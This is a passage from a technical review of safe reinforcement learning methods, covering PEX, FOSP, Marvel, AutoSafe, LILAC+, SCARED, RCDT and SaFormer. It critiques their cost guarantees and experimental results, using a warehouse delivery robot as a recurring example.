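Q is the estimated future reward after the action, and α, the *temperature*, sets how random the choice is. When α is low, the rule almost always picks the action with the higher estimate. As α rises, it gets closer to picking either action with equal probability. The formula maximises the average estimated reward plus α times a bonus for randomness.

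On 15 simulated maze and locomotion tasks, PEX earned more reward overall than any of eight alternatives. Performance dropped clearly when Zhang and colleagues kept training the old policy too. A single network of about twice the size gave little benefit, so the improvement did not come from the extra parameters. After training, the agent still used both policies, in different states. The experiments measured only reward and had no costs or budget.

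Freezing the old policy keeps its parameters fixed, but the choice between the old and new policies depends on the estimate Q, which keeps changing during online learning. If Q comes to overestimate the value of the new policy's proposed actions on the old delivery route, the robot will stop using the old policy there.

### Subtracting cost from reward

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, adapted PEX to tasks with costs and call their version safe policy expansion. They keep the formula but replace Q with a score:

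$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\frac{Q_r(s,a)}{\bar R}-\frac{Q_c(s,a)}{\bar C}$$

$Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the estimated future reward and cost. $\bar R$ and $\bar C$ are the totals for an episode with the highest possible reward or cost at every step, so both fractions normally lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the frozen policy's action scores 0.5, the new policy's action scores 0.6 and the temperature is 0.1. The new policy acts with probability

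$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.6-0.5)/0.1}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\approx 73\%$$

Two actions can have the same score but different costs, and the rule is then equally likely to choose either. For example, an action with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.4 scores 0.5, as does an action with a reward of 0.5 and no cost. In a 100-step round with a cost of at most 1 per step and no discounting, a cost of 0.4 means 40 near-collisions. One extra near-collision lowers the score by only 0.01, so if two actions are otherwise equal, the robot still takes the one with the extra near-collision 47.5% of the time.

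The rule does not use the budget. A robot that has already had 24 near-collisions in a round chooses the same way as one that has had none. SOOPER's switching test, by contrast, includes the cost accumulated so far in the round.

In the earlier example with policies that average 15 and 65 near-collisions, the coin-toss rule ran the new policy in at most 20% of rounds to stay within budget. Suppose FOSP's rule made the same choice once per round, and the normalised rewards were 0.3 for the safe policy and 0.9 for the new one. The scores would be 0.15 and 0.25, so the robot would run the new policy in 73% of rounds and average about 52 near-collisions, more than twice the budget.

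The rule also never gives an action zero probability. At a temperature of 0.1, it still has a 0.67% chance of picking an action that scores 0.5 less than the alternative. If the new policy proposes such an action at each of 100 steps, the robot has a 49% chance of taking at least one of them.

The paper leaves two details of the rule unclear. Its text describes choosing a policy in every state, but its pseudocode picks one policy for a whole episode. It also lists the temperature as 10, but scores can differ by at most 2, so the better action would be chosen at most 55% of the time. PEX used an *inverse* temperature of 10 in its maze tasks, so the intended temperature may be 0.1.

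Any protection therefore has to come from the policies themselves and from accurate estimates. FOSP trains the new policy with the estimated chance φ of reaching a forbidden state, the function that Ganai and colleagues introduced. Apart from constant factors, each action's weight in training is

$$(1-\varphi)\,A_r-\varphi\,A_c$$

where $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the extra reward and extra cost to expect from the action. Where φ is 10%, reward counts nine times as much as cost, and where φ is 90%, the reverse holds. This makes the new policy more careful near danger, but it does not enforce a limit either.

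### FOSP in simulation and on a robot arm

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five tasks in which a simulated robot uses camera images to steer among hazards. FOSP first learned from 600 recorded episodes, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy, and then trained online for 500,000 steps. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Cost before | Cost after 20,000 steps | Cost at the end | Reward before | Reward at the end |
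|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| Press a button | 9.6 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Push an object | 18.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Reach a goal, more hazards | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| Reach a goal with a car, more hazards | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 14.5 |

All of these averages are below 25, including those of the starting policies. The cost rose at the start on only one task, where it more than doubled before falling. Individual episodes may have had much higher costs than the average.

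SafeDreamer, a similar method without a second policy, ended with less reward on all five tasks and a higher cost on four. But the two methods also differ in how they train offline. To isolate the effect of policy addition, Cao and colleagues removed it on the fourth task and fine-tuned the original policy directly. This made the transition from offline to online training less smooth, which is useful evidence for policy addition, though from only one task.

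An agent trained offline only on safe episodes unexpectedly became aggressive and often violated the constraints. Its world model's training data contained no costs, so the model predicted zero cost everywhere. Training only on unsafe episodes made the agent too cautious to finish the task. A warehouse whose logs all come from one very careful controller could also end up with an aggressive agent, and would need some examples of near-collisions, perhaps from a simulator.

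The next experiment used a real robot arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. A person had controlled the arm remotely to record 200 movements, 50 of which touched an obstacle. The arm was then tested on three tasks that were not in the recordings. One changed the shape of the obstacles, one changed the shape of the target, and one added more obstacles. Each percentage below comes from 20 trials.

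| New task | Success before / during / after fine-tuning | Collisions before / during / after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% / 45% / 65% | 50% / 40% / 20% |
| 2 | 30% / 35% / 60% | 50% / 45% / 30% |
| 3 | 20% / 40% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 20% |

Across the three tasks, successes rose from 18 to 35 out of 60 tests and collisions fell from 32 to 14, though 20 tests per task are too few to estimate the rate for any one task precisely. The paper says elsewhere that FOSP learned these tasks with zero violations. This contradicts the table, though it may be true of the example runs the paper illustrates.

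Before fine-tuning, the policy hit an obstacle in at least half of the tests on every new task. Freezing it therefore preserved a policy that was unsafe on those tasks, and the selection rule often had no safe proposal to choose. The arm trials also had no version without policy addition, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the second policy.

FOSP also depends on hazards looking familiar. In simulation, the agent struggled to finish the same kind of task when the hazards and goals looked different. Cao and colleagues expect the arm to fail if the obstacles and the target swap colours.

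### Why costs jump when fine-tuning begins

Engineers can also keep a single policy and try to make the start of fine-tuning safer. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Marvel. The researchers first examined why simply continuing to train an offline policy online often fails, and found two causes.

One problem is that the value estimates are wrong for online learning. Offline methods raise the estimated cost of actions missing from the recordings to keep the policy away from them, and most recorded actions have no cost. The estimated cost is therefore low for familiar actions and high for unfamiliar ones, so the agent hardly explores. In one task, a simulated ball earns reward by moving in a circle, and the cost budget is 20. The offline policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11. After 100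 updates of direct fine-tuning, it earned 55 at a cost of 0.

The other cause is the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier. On the same task, an offline method ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed about 0.65. Starting at 1,500 would stop the agent from exploring, and starting at 0 would mean no penalty until the agent had gone over budget.

Direct fine-tuning can therefore fail in either direction. During fine-tuning, the average cost rose from 14 to 71 after 100 updates on a task where a car drives in a circle, and from 17 to 181 after 800 updates on a running task.

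Marvel corrects the estimates before the agent goes online. It holds the policy fixed and re-estimates the policy's future reward and cost from the recordings, without the offline penalties. In the ball task, Chen and colleagues found that the rank correlation between estimated and actual costs rose from 0.17 to 0.83 for situations in the recordings. For randomly chosen situations it rose from −0.25 to 0.36, so the estimates were still poor where exploration is most likely to take the agent.

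Once the agent is online, Marvel sets the multiplier by

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\;K_p e+I+K_d D\}$$

where e is the recent excess over the budget, I is the accumulated excess and D is the recent rise in cost. The standard Lagrangian update uses only I. In the first warehouse example, a cost of 45 under a budget of 25 raised the multiplier by 0.2. With $K_p=0.05$, the first term would add 1 as soon as e reached 20, and would disappear again when the excess did. The method builds on the controller of Stooke and colleagues, but also adjusts $K_p$, $K_d$ and the rate at which I grows. It reacts more strongly when the cost is over budget and more gently when it is under.

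On the ball task, Marvel reached a reward of 580 with a cost of 19.2 after 100 updates. Each update used three episodes, so a robot that runs 50 episodes a day would need six days to complete the 100 updates. On all six tasks in the main comparison, Marvel's average cost was at or below 20 at both reported checkpoints.

Those checkpoints leave out the first episodes, in which the cost may spike, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The corrected estimates contribute to the spike because they include a bonus for uncertain actions, which encourages exploration. The spike can also last longer. With a different offline method on a driving task, the cost rose from 17 for the starting policy to 60 after 100 updates, and fell back below 20 only later. Marvel learns quickly from a safe starting policy, but it does not guarantee that every policy along the way is safe.

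### A safe policy inside an unsafe agent

The same experiments included a version of PEX with Marvel's multiplier controller. The table shows the average costs on four of the six tasks, all with a budget of 20.

| Task | Offline policy | PEX, 100 updates | PEX, 500 updates | Marvel, 500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 11 | 119.7 | 39.9 | 19.8 |
| Ball, run | 3 | 42.9 | 88.8 | 5.5 |
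| Car, circle | 14 | 69.4 | 142.9 | 19.5 |
| Car, run | 72 | 112.5 | 38.8 | 18.2 |

On the first three tasks, the agent far exceeded its budget even though it always had a policy available that stayed within it. PEX stayed within budget on the other two tasks and earned the most reward of any method on one of them. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the uncorrected value estimates. FOSP's costs were much lower, but its tasks and training were different, and neither paper tests the other's method.

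A stricter selection rule can put a limit into the choice. In the robot-arm method of Li and colleagues, the frozen recovery policy takes over unless

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma^{k}\,\Pr(\text{failure at step } t+k)\le\varepsilon$$

where H is the number of steps that the world model looks ahead. An action that fails the test has no chance of being the one the robot takes. The division of labour also differs from PEX. The task policy goes on training from its offline parameters, and the frozen network only handles escapes.

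SOOPER, which also improved a policy trained on recordings, applies a threshold to the cost of the whole round. Engineers could combine that test with FOSP's score. The system would use the score to choose between actions until the new policy's action failed the test, and the frozen policy would then take over for the rest of the round. The frozen policy would have to meet SOOPER's demanding conditions for a fallback, which the one on FOSP's robot arm clearly did not.

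*CAPS*, a baseline in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses the current cost limit to switch between frozen, pre-trained policies with different balances of reward and cost.

### Blending the two actions

Instead of choosing between two actions, an agent can mix them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, introduce AutoSafe, which executes

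$$a=(1-w)\,a_{\text{new}}+w\,a_{\text{safe}},\qquad w=\frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

The safety margin m is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. The agent learns a number p that sets how late the safe controller steps in. Halfway to the boundary, the safe controller has a weight of 38% if p is 1 and 0.7% if p is 10. At a weight of 38%, if the new policy's action is to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the safe controller's is to brake at 1.5 m/s², the robot roughly holds its speed. Random exploration shrinks along with the new policy's weight, and at the boundary the safe controller has full control.

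Blending is meant to help the agent learn. When an ordinary filter replaces an action, the outcome no longer depends on the action the learner proposed, so the learner finds out little about how to avoid the next override. Cao and colleagues tested this on a cart balancing a pole, which had to move to a point 10 or 20 centimetres from where the safe controller would take it. With abrupt switching, the rate of overrides stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the value estimates got worse, whereas with blending the safe controller's weight kept falling.

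Averaging two sensible actions can be dangerous, as with the pillar that the robot can pass on either side. To avoid this, AutoSafe relies on a certified region, which is an ellipsoid of states where a simple feedback controller can keep the machine safe. Engineers compute both the controller and the ellipsoid from a model of the machine. Every state in the ellipsoid satisfies the constraints, so the ellipsoid cannot contain a pillar. AutoSafe's safe policy is therefore a controller designed from known dynamics, whereas PEX and FOSP use a network trained on recordings.

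The table compares AutoSafe with a filter that uses the same safe controller but switches abruptly. Violations are totaled over training and averaged over five runs.

| Task | AutoSafe: violations | AutoSafe: reward | Abrupt filter: violations | Abrupt filter: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0 | 478 | 0 | 385 |
| Blood glucose control | 0 | −131 | 0 | −124 |
| Drone | 0 | 741 | 50 | 18 |
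| Four-legged robot | 0 | 2,015 | 0.2 | 1,881 |

AutoSafe's zero violations on the last two tasks depend on a setting that gives the safe controller full control while half of the original safety margin is still left. Without this reserve, AutoSafe averaged one violation per training run on each task. The reserve also increased the drone's reward, but it cut the four-legged robot's reward by about 42%, from 3,485 to 2,015.

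AutoSafe also trained a policy on a real cart-pole with an onboard Raspberry Pi, at 50 commands a second. In three runs, the policy improved while staying safe, and the weight given to the safe controller fell during training.

In another simulated test, the cart had to follow a moving target while two moving obstacles narrowed the stretch of track it could use. AutoSafe adjusted its certified region with a direct formula as the obstacles moved, and the cart broke no constraint in the evaluation episode the paper shows. A drone also reached its goal past an obstacle placed at random positions. These are example runs, so they don't provide a failure rate.

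In both cases, the system received the current constraints as input. A warehouse robot has similar information if its sensors reliably track a forklift blocking part of an aisle. If the floor becomes slippery, the constraints stay the same, but the controller may no longer be able to stop the robot inside the region that engineers certified on a dry floor.

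## Adapting to changed dynamics, new tasks and new cost limits

The warehouse robot needs 1.33 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If a new floor coating cuts its braking rate by a third, the stopping distance rises to 2 metres. A confidence set learned from a thousand rounds on the old floor excludes such weak braking, so the true dynamics now lie outside the set and the certificates based on it no longer hold. More data from the old floor would not have prevented this, because it would only have made the set narrower.

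If the floor or the brakes start to behave differently, a delivery robot has to notice the change and stay safe until it has learned the new dynamics. A new delivery job raises a similar problem because it puts the robot in situations that its data do not cover. A lower cost limit is easier to handle because the floor and the brakes behave as before.

### Tightening constraints before conditions change

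*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) introduces LILAC+, a safety layer that adjusts its constraints to the current operating conditions, called the *context*. In the driving experiments, the context is how dense the traffic is, how aggressively other cars drive and how noisy the sensors are. A detector estimates the present context κ, and a predictor forecasts it over the next H steps. LILAC+ uses the estimate and the forecast to build three kinds of constraint.

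*Context-based constraints* change the safety thresholds. For example, if the predictor forecasts denser traffic, the car must keep a longer gap to the vehicle in front.

*Adaptation-speed constraints* compare how fast the context is changing with how fast the agent can cope:

$$\rho_t=\frac{v_{\text{req}}}{v_{\text{cap}}},\qquad v_{\text{req}}=\frac{\text{distance between the forecast and present contexts}}{H}$$

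LILAC+ estimates the capacity $v_{\text{cap}}$ from the largest recent change after which the agent returned to permitted actions without using its fallback. LILAC+ tightens the thresholds further when ρ exceeds 1.

*Soft-to-hard constraints* turn the rest of the cost budget into a limit for the next step:

$$\tau_t=\frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max\{0,\rho_t-1\}}$$

Here $B_t$ is the unused budget, $N_t$ is the number of steps left and $R_t$ is the predicted risk. The settings α and β determine how strongly the limit responds. Suppose the warehouse robot has used 13 of its 25 near-collisions and has 60 steps left, so its unused budget is 0.2 near-collisions per step. With R = 1, ρ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2, the limit falls to 0.067.

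If every step's actual cost stayed below its limit, the round could not exceed the budget. But a near-collision has a cost of 1, so for the robot the limit can only cap the chance of a near-collision, here at 6.7%. Several near-collisions could still take the round over budget.

An action must satisfy all three constraints. If it fails one, LILAC+ either replaces it with an action that satisfies them all or uses a fallback. The constraints can also serve as penalties during training.

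Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car that had to merge onto a highway while the traffic conditions changed. The table gives averages over 30 runs. Violations are the number of time steps with a safety violation, and clearance measures the distance the car kept from other vehicles.

| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.1 | 177.6 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.8 | 119.5 | 2,024 |
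| LILAC+ | 1.6 | 109.7 | 1,913 |

LILAC+ had about two-thirds fewer violations than the fixed constraints and earned 8% less reward. It also kept less clearance on average, so the drop in violations does not seem to come simply from always staying farther away. But the fixed constraints had already removed 97% of the violations, and the comparison included no established constrained learning method.

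The test also made detection unrealistically easy, because the detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A warehouse robot, for example, has to infer how slippery the floor is from its own braking, and by then it may already be moving too fast.

Forecasting has a similar weakness. The predictor counts how often one context has followed another and is biased towards predicting no change. It works when conditions change in familiar patterns, such as traffic that builds up every afternoon. But just before the first oil spill, it would predict a dry floor, so the adaptation-speed constraint would not tighten.

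LILAC+ is therefore safe only under certain conditions. Tomashevskiy's argument assumes that detection and forecasts are accurate enough, that changes are limited over the forecast period, and that the constraints are right for each context. It also assumes that the step limits divide the budget correctly and that a safe action or a working fallback always exists. LILAC+ has no regret bound, although other theoretical work provides such bounds for changing environments.

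### When change outpaces learning

A companion paper by Tomashevskiy (2026), *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, develops the second constraint into a method called ASASC-NS. Its premise is that a situation can be unsafe because the agent would not adapt in time, even if a fully adapted agent could handle it. For example, the robot might need 500 steps to learn to drive safely on an oily floor but reach a crowded aisle after 50.

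ASASC-NS infers the context from the agent's latest transitions. A neural network learns to condense them into a list of numbers that helps predict the next state. A second network forecasts these numbers ten updates ahead. The distance A between the current and forecast contexts measures how much adaptation is required.

The capacity C comes from earlier training. Engineers collect the changes after which the agent's violation rate stayed below a chosen level over the next 1,000 steps, and set C to a high quantile of their sizes. When ρ = A/C exceeds 1, the highest predicted risk that an action may carry falls from its normal value $\tau_0$ to

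$$\tau_0-\lambda(\rho-1)$$

With $\tau_0$ = 0.3, λ = 0.2 and ρ = 1.5, the limit is 0.2. If the agent proposes a riskier action, the filter replaces it with the permitted action that has the lowest predicted risk, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted. ASASC-NS can also subtract a penalty from the reward during training when ρ exceeds 1.

The calibration of C uses only changes from which the agent recovered, so failures do not affect it. Suppose the agent recovered from changes of size 1, 2 and 3 but failed after another change of size 2. C could still be close to 3, and the method would treat the next change of size 2 as manageable.

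Tomashevskiy tested the method on the same merging task, with ten training runs for each version. The table shows the share of time steps with a violation.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000-step stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Training penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Action filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
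| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Using both mechanisms lowered the violation rate after a change by about a third. The filter alone did better on the other two measures.

These figures are of little use for judging recovery from a single change, though, because the traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step, which meant about 500 changes in each 1,000-step window. In further tests with rarer switches, the method still had fewer violations than the unprotected agent, but even in the slowest setting the conditions changed every 100 steps on average.

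In the two middle rows, the worst 1,000-step stretch also has a lower violation rate than the average of such stretches, which is impossible by definition. The paper does not report task reward, so the car may have become safer partly by driving too cautiously to be useful.

The theory behind the method is conditional too. If an agent has a violation probability p in its old context, and the context then moves by a distance δ, the new probability is at most

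$$p+L\delta$$

where L limits how strongly the context affects the dynamics and the costs. With p = 1%, L = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 6%. Like the slope limit for floor grip, L has to come from engineers. A second result shows that the filter does not increase the predicted risk of the next step, provided the risk estimates rank the actions correctly.

### Keeping safety through a sequence of tasks

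An agent that adapts well to a new task may forget how to do the old one safely. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) sets the goal that the current policy must satisfy the cost limit on every task so far, and that its reward on each earlier task must be at most ε below the best it could earn there.

The experiments tested eight algorithms on three simulated sequences of stages. In the first, a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah had to stay below 3.2 metres per second while it repeatedly lost a leg and got it back. The second gave a four-legged robot similar damage and a lower speed limit. In the third, a robot arm closed a tap, pressed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated all three, with a coffee mug in its way. The cost was the mug's tilt angle, up to 90 degrees. Each stage lasted one million steps for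 the running robots and two million for the arm.

The algorithms included ordinary PPO, CPO, and a Lagrangian method with the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues. Other algorithms added EWC, which penalizes changes to important parameters. Coursey and colleagues also proposed Safe EWC, which combines EWC with a penalty of 5 reward points per unit of cost.

The table shows averages over five training runs. Forgetting is the drop in performance between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of what the agent had gained by training on it.

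| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Total cost | Arm: success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 24% | 7,368 | 89% | 44% | 112,000 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 24% | 6,423 | 88% | 37% | 130,000 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 59% | 496 | 85% | 56% | 69,000 |
| PID Lagrangian | 1,488 | 24% | 577 | 1% | −62% | 18,000 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 18% | 393 | 14% | 7% | 25,000 |

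No method did well on every measure. EWC alone did little for safety, because it preserves whatever the agent learned, including unsafe behavior. CPO kept costs fairly low but lost more than half of its gains to forgetting. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both HalfCheetah and the four-legged robot, with little forgetting on HalfCheetah.

Safe EWC mostly stopped completing its tasks with the arm. Because the arm rarely reached the button, it also rarely tipped the mug, and the agent had learned little that it could forget. The choice of penalty may explain part of this. With a penalty factor of 5, the running robot loses 5 points for each step above the speed limit, but the arm loses up to 450 points for each step that the mug lies on its side. This is the long-standing difficulty of choosing a fixed penalty in advance. The arm's costs also varied greatly between runs and tasks, so the differences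 between methods are uncertain.

The most worrying result for an agent that starts out safe is that CPO's cost jumped when the task changed. It jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and again when the arm later returned to the button, a task it had already practised. A warehouse could have the same problem if it gave a robot a new route and assumed that it would still keep away from people.

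Coursey and colleagues also tried to make the agent forget unsafe behaviour. Their second method, Cost-Fisher EWC, gives recorded steps with higher costs less influence on which parameters EWC protects. A step with cost c is weighted by 1/(1 + c), so a step with the mug on its side counts only about 1% as much as a step with no cost. This barely lowered the cost on HalfCheetah and did not lower it on the four-legged robot. Unsafe habits that still earn reward can persist even when EWC does not protect them.

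In another experiment, they moved Safe EWC's cost penalty from the reward to the training loss. The total cost rose from 393 to 6,423, and every reported figure exactly matched that of PPO with EWC. They suggest that the penalty was too weak in the loss. A simpler explanation, which fits the exact match, is that a recorded cost is a constant, so adding it to the loss does not change how training updates the parameters.

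The agents knew when each task began, so the study does not account for errors in detecting task changes. It measured safety but did not prove it, and the agents did not begin with a safe policy. SafeAdapt proves that each update preserves safety on old tasks, but only for tasks with a complete list of dangerous states.

### New tasks with a frozen network

An agent can also adapt without changing its parameters. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, engineers train a network on many tasks and then freeze it. The network receives the history of its earlier episodes as input and uses it to choose better actions. On a new task, only this history changes, so adaptation cannot overwrite an earlier skill.

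Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost budget to this approach. Their method, SCARED, also tells the network how much of the budget remains in the current episode. During the initial training, it plays K episodes on each task and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;\mathbb{E}[C_k]-d\}$$

where $R_k$ and $C_k$ are the total reward and cost of episode k. The multiplier λ then changes in proportion to the excess of the *worst* episode. Suppose three episodes have expected costs of 10, 40 and 20 under a budget of 25. Added together, they are 5 under budget, so a multiplier based on the sum would fall. SCARED penalises the excess of 15 in the second episode and raises the multiplier. Cheap episodes cannot pay for expensive ones, just as in positive violation.

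Moeini and colleagues prove that if this training settles at a fixed point, the policy keeps every episode's expected cost within budget and earns the highest possible reward under that limit. They do not prove that training reaches a fixed point, and the proof assumes that each policy update finds the best possible policy, which neural-network training cannot ensure. Training also cannot enforce the budget on tasks it did not include, so for new tasks they measure safety but do not prove it.

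The main tests used a 9 × 9 grid with a goal and 25 obstacles. The agent saw only its own position and incurred a cost of 1 each time it stepped on an obstacle. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in testing. Moeini and colleagues argue that this is harder than the usual tests, where new goals lie between familiar ones and an agent can interpolate. They ran a similar test with two simulated robots moving in continuous space.

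The training and test distributions differed greatly but still overlapped. Under the formula in the paper's main text, a cell next to the centre had about 4.5 times the weight of one four squares from the centre in training, and testing reversed this ratio. Obstacles near the edge were therefore unusual in training but not impossible. A theorem in the paper shows that the two distributions separate completely in the limit, but the tests used a moderate setting.

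As the history grew, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell in all the test environments, including two where running robots faced new speed limits within the range used in training. It outperformed a network that imitated the learning histories of a safe algorithm, as well as two methods that updated their parameters on each new task. With a higher cost budget, SCARED took more risks and earned more reward, and almost all episodes stayed within budget. The methods that updated their parameters behaved much the same whatever the budget.

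These experiments tested SCARED on unfamiliar maps, but with cost budgets within the range it had trained on. On the grid, it trained with budgets from 1 to 15 and was tested with budgets from 1 to 10. For the two robots in continuous space, budgets ranged from 10 to 50 in both training and testing.

On a new map, the agent also finds obstacles by hitting them. That is acceptable when a collision counts for one point out of ten, but not when the obstacle is a person. The network could also take in only 1,500 steps of history. A warehouse robot with 100-step rounds would fill that in 15 rounds, and Moeini and colleagues found SCARED did worse with shorter histories.

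### A new cost limit for the same task

If the warehouse lowers its limit from 25 near-collisions to 15, a robot with a valid confidence set can compare its existing pessimistic estimates with the new limit. A route with an estimate of 13 stays certified, but one estimated at 18 does not. The robot also could no longer use a fallback that causes 18 near-collisions. Most neural-network policies have no such estimates, and a network trained for one limit usually has to be retrained for another.

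One way to avoid retraining is to make the cost limit an input. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with RCDT, which learns only from recorded episodes. At each recorded step, the network receives the reward and cost still to come in the episode and learns to predict the action taken. At run time, engineers enter the total reward and cost they want. If they set a cost target of 15 near-collisions and one occurs, the network next receives a target of 14.

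Plain imitation of this kind treats the cost budget as a target to match instead of an upper limit. RCDT therefore gives more weight to recorded episodes with high reward and low cost. It also adds a learned estimate of future reward and a cost penalty that grows when the estimated cost is above a reference level.

Engineers can also ask for a combination that the recordings do not contain. Bai and colleagues study this for the plain version, assuming unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy. They bound the shortfall between the requested total and the expected result by

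$$k\,\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2$$

Here α is the share of recorded episodes that achieved the requested reward and cost, measured at the starting state where that share is smallest. H is the number of steps, ε is the chance that a step has an unusual outcome, and k is an unspecified constant. With H = 100, ε = 0.0001 and k = 1, the bound is 12 when α is 10%, and 102 when α is 1%. If no recorded episode matches the request, the bound is infinite.

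Even for familiar targets, the theorem as printed does not limit how far cost can exceed the target, which a safety guarantee must do. Its cost inequality limits only how far cost can fall below the target. The theorem also leaves out the weights and penalties that distinguish RCDT. The evidence for RCDT's safety is therefore empirical.

Bai and colleagues tested one RCDT policy per task on 34 simulated tasks, each with three cost limits. The ratio of cost to limit, averaged over the three limits, was at most 1 on 29 tasks, compared with 23 for the plain version. However, a policy that ignored its input and always had a cost of 16 would exceed a limit of 10 by 60%, yet its average ratio over limits of 10, 20 and 40 would be 0.93, which counts as safe. These averages therefore cannot confirm that RCDT meets the tightest limit, and they do not separate limits inside the recorded range from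 any outside it.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two alternatives, CCAC and CAPS. CCAC uses the limit as an input to both the policy and the value estimates, which is meant to help it generalise to limits absent from training. Its value estimates for unfamiliar limits are still extrapolations, and the design doesn't guarantee that they are correct. CAPS can only switch between its pre-trained policies. If the most cautious of these averages 12 near-collisions and the new limit is 8, switching is unlikely to help, because none of the policies learned to keep near-collisions that low. Neither description includes a safety guarantee or a success rate for limits beyond the training data.

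### Training for limits outside the recorded data

The earlier *SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), however, was tested under cost limits stricter than any in its recordings. It also gives the network the cost limit and the remaining budget, but it checks the network's proposals before the agent acts. The network suggests a batch of actions and predicts the future reward of each. A second network predicts each action's future cost and rejects those it predicts would exceed the remaining budget. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward.

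In nine comparisons on three simulated running robots, SaFormer stayed within the cost limit every time with the check and only three times without it. The cost was the total force applied by the motors, a proxy for wear.

For HalfCheetah, the researchers tested SaFormer on 12 cost limits, each met by 10% to 50% of the recorded episodes. SaFormer satisfied 11 of them without retraining. It exceeded the other limit, 3,928, with an average cost of 4,203. The data set for that test had only 202 episodes, so it contained few examples of staying below the limit.

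They then removed every episode with a cost below 3,928 and asked for still lower costs. The table shows SaFormer's average cost before and after it trained on 200 new episodes that it collected itself.

| Limit | Before online training | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| 3,700 | 4,046 | 3,656 |
| 3,800 | 4,139 | 3,722 |
| 3,900 | 4,164 | 3,837 |
| 3,928 | 4,203 | 3,853 |

Before online training, SaFormer reduced its cost when given stricter limits but still exceeded them. When the limit fell by 228, from 3,928 to 3,700, the cost fell by 157. Its cost check could not bring the cost within the limits because the second network had also learned only from the higher-cost episodes. After online training, the average cost was below every limit in the table.

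While collecting data, SaFormer targets a stricter cost limit than the one it must finally meet, so that its episodes include lower-cost behaviour. This does not keep the episodes within the real limit, and the main results do not include their costs. The early episodes probably exceeded the limit, because the policy was already over it at the start.

Some extra motor wear during 200 episodes may be acceptable if it leads to a better policy. For the warehouse robot, however, 200 rounds would mean four days of driving among people with a policy known to exceed the new cost limit. The warehouse could avoid this by collecting the rounds in an empty aisle, or by adding a fallback that already meets the limit of 15 and takes over as in SOOPER.

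## What cannot be guaranteed while conditions change

Suppose the warehouse robot could take a shortcut it has never driven. Its data fit two possibilities equally well: the shortcut causes 100 near-collisions per round, or it causes none. The robot's usual route causes 15, and the budget is 25. Under the coin-toss rule described earlier, the robot can take the shortcut in at most about 12% of rounds, which keeps the expected number of near-collisions within budget even if the shortcut causes 100. If the warehouse forbids even a small chance of a round over budget, the robot can never take the shortcut, and it permanently loses the extra deliveries if the shortcut is harmless.

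With the 12% allowance, the robot first takes the shortcut after eight or nine rounds on average, and learns from that trip whether the shortcut is harmless. If it is, the robot can use it in every later round, as long as it stays harmless.

Now suppose that contractors may resurface the floor on any night without notice, and that the new coating could raise the shortcut's cost from 0 to 100. Each morning, even after a thousand safe trips, the robot cannot tell whether the shortcut is still safe, because those trips would have gone the same way whether or not the floor changed last night. To be certain of staying within budget, the robot has to keep treating the shortcut as untested. If the shortcut delivers 24 bins a round and the usual route 16, the robot averages about 17 instead of 24.

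The usual route has the same problem, since the figure of 15 was measured on the old floor. If the new coating could raise that figure above 25, no mixture of the two routes is safe. Engineers need at least one policy, such as staying parked, that they know will stay safe after the change, and they need evidence for this other than the robot's past rounds.

An assumption about how often changes happen would help bound the average number of near-collisions. If the floor changes on one night in a thousand, and a shortcut that was harmless yesterday causes 100 near-collisions after a change, the expected number today is only 0.1. That satisfies a limit on the average, but people in the aisle on the morning after a change still face 100 near-collisions.

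### Why no learner can keep up with arbitrary change

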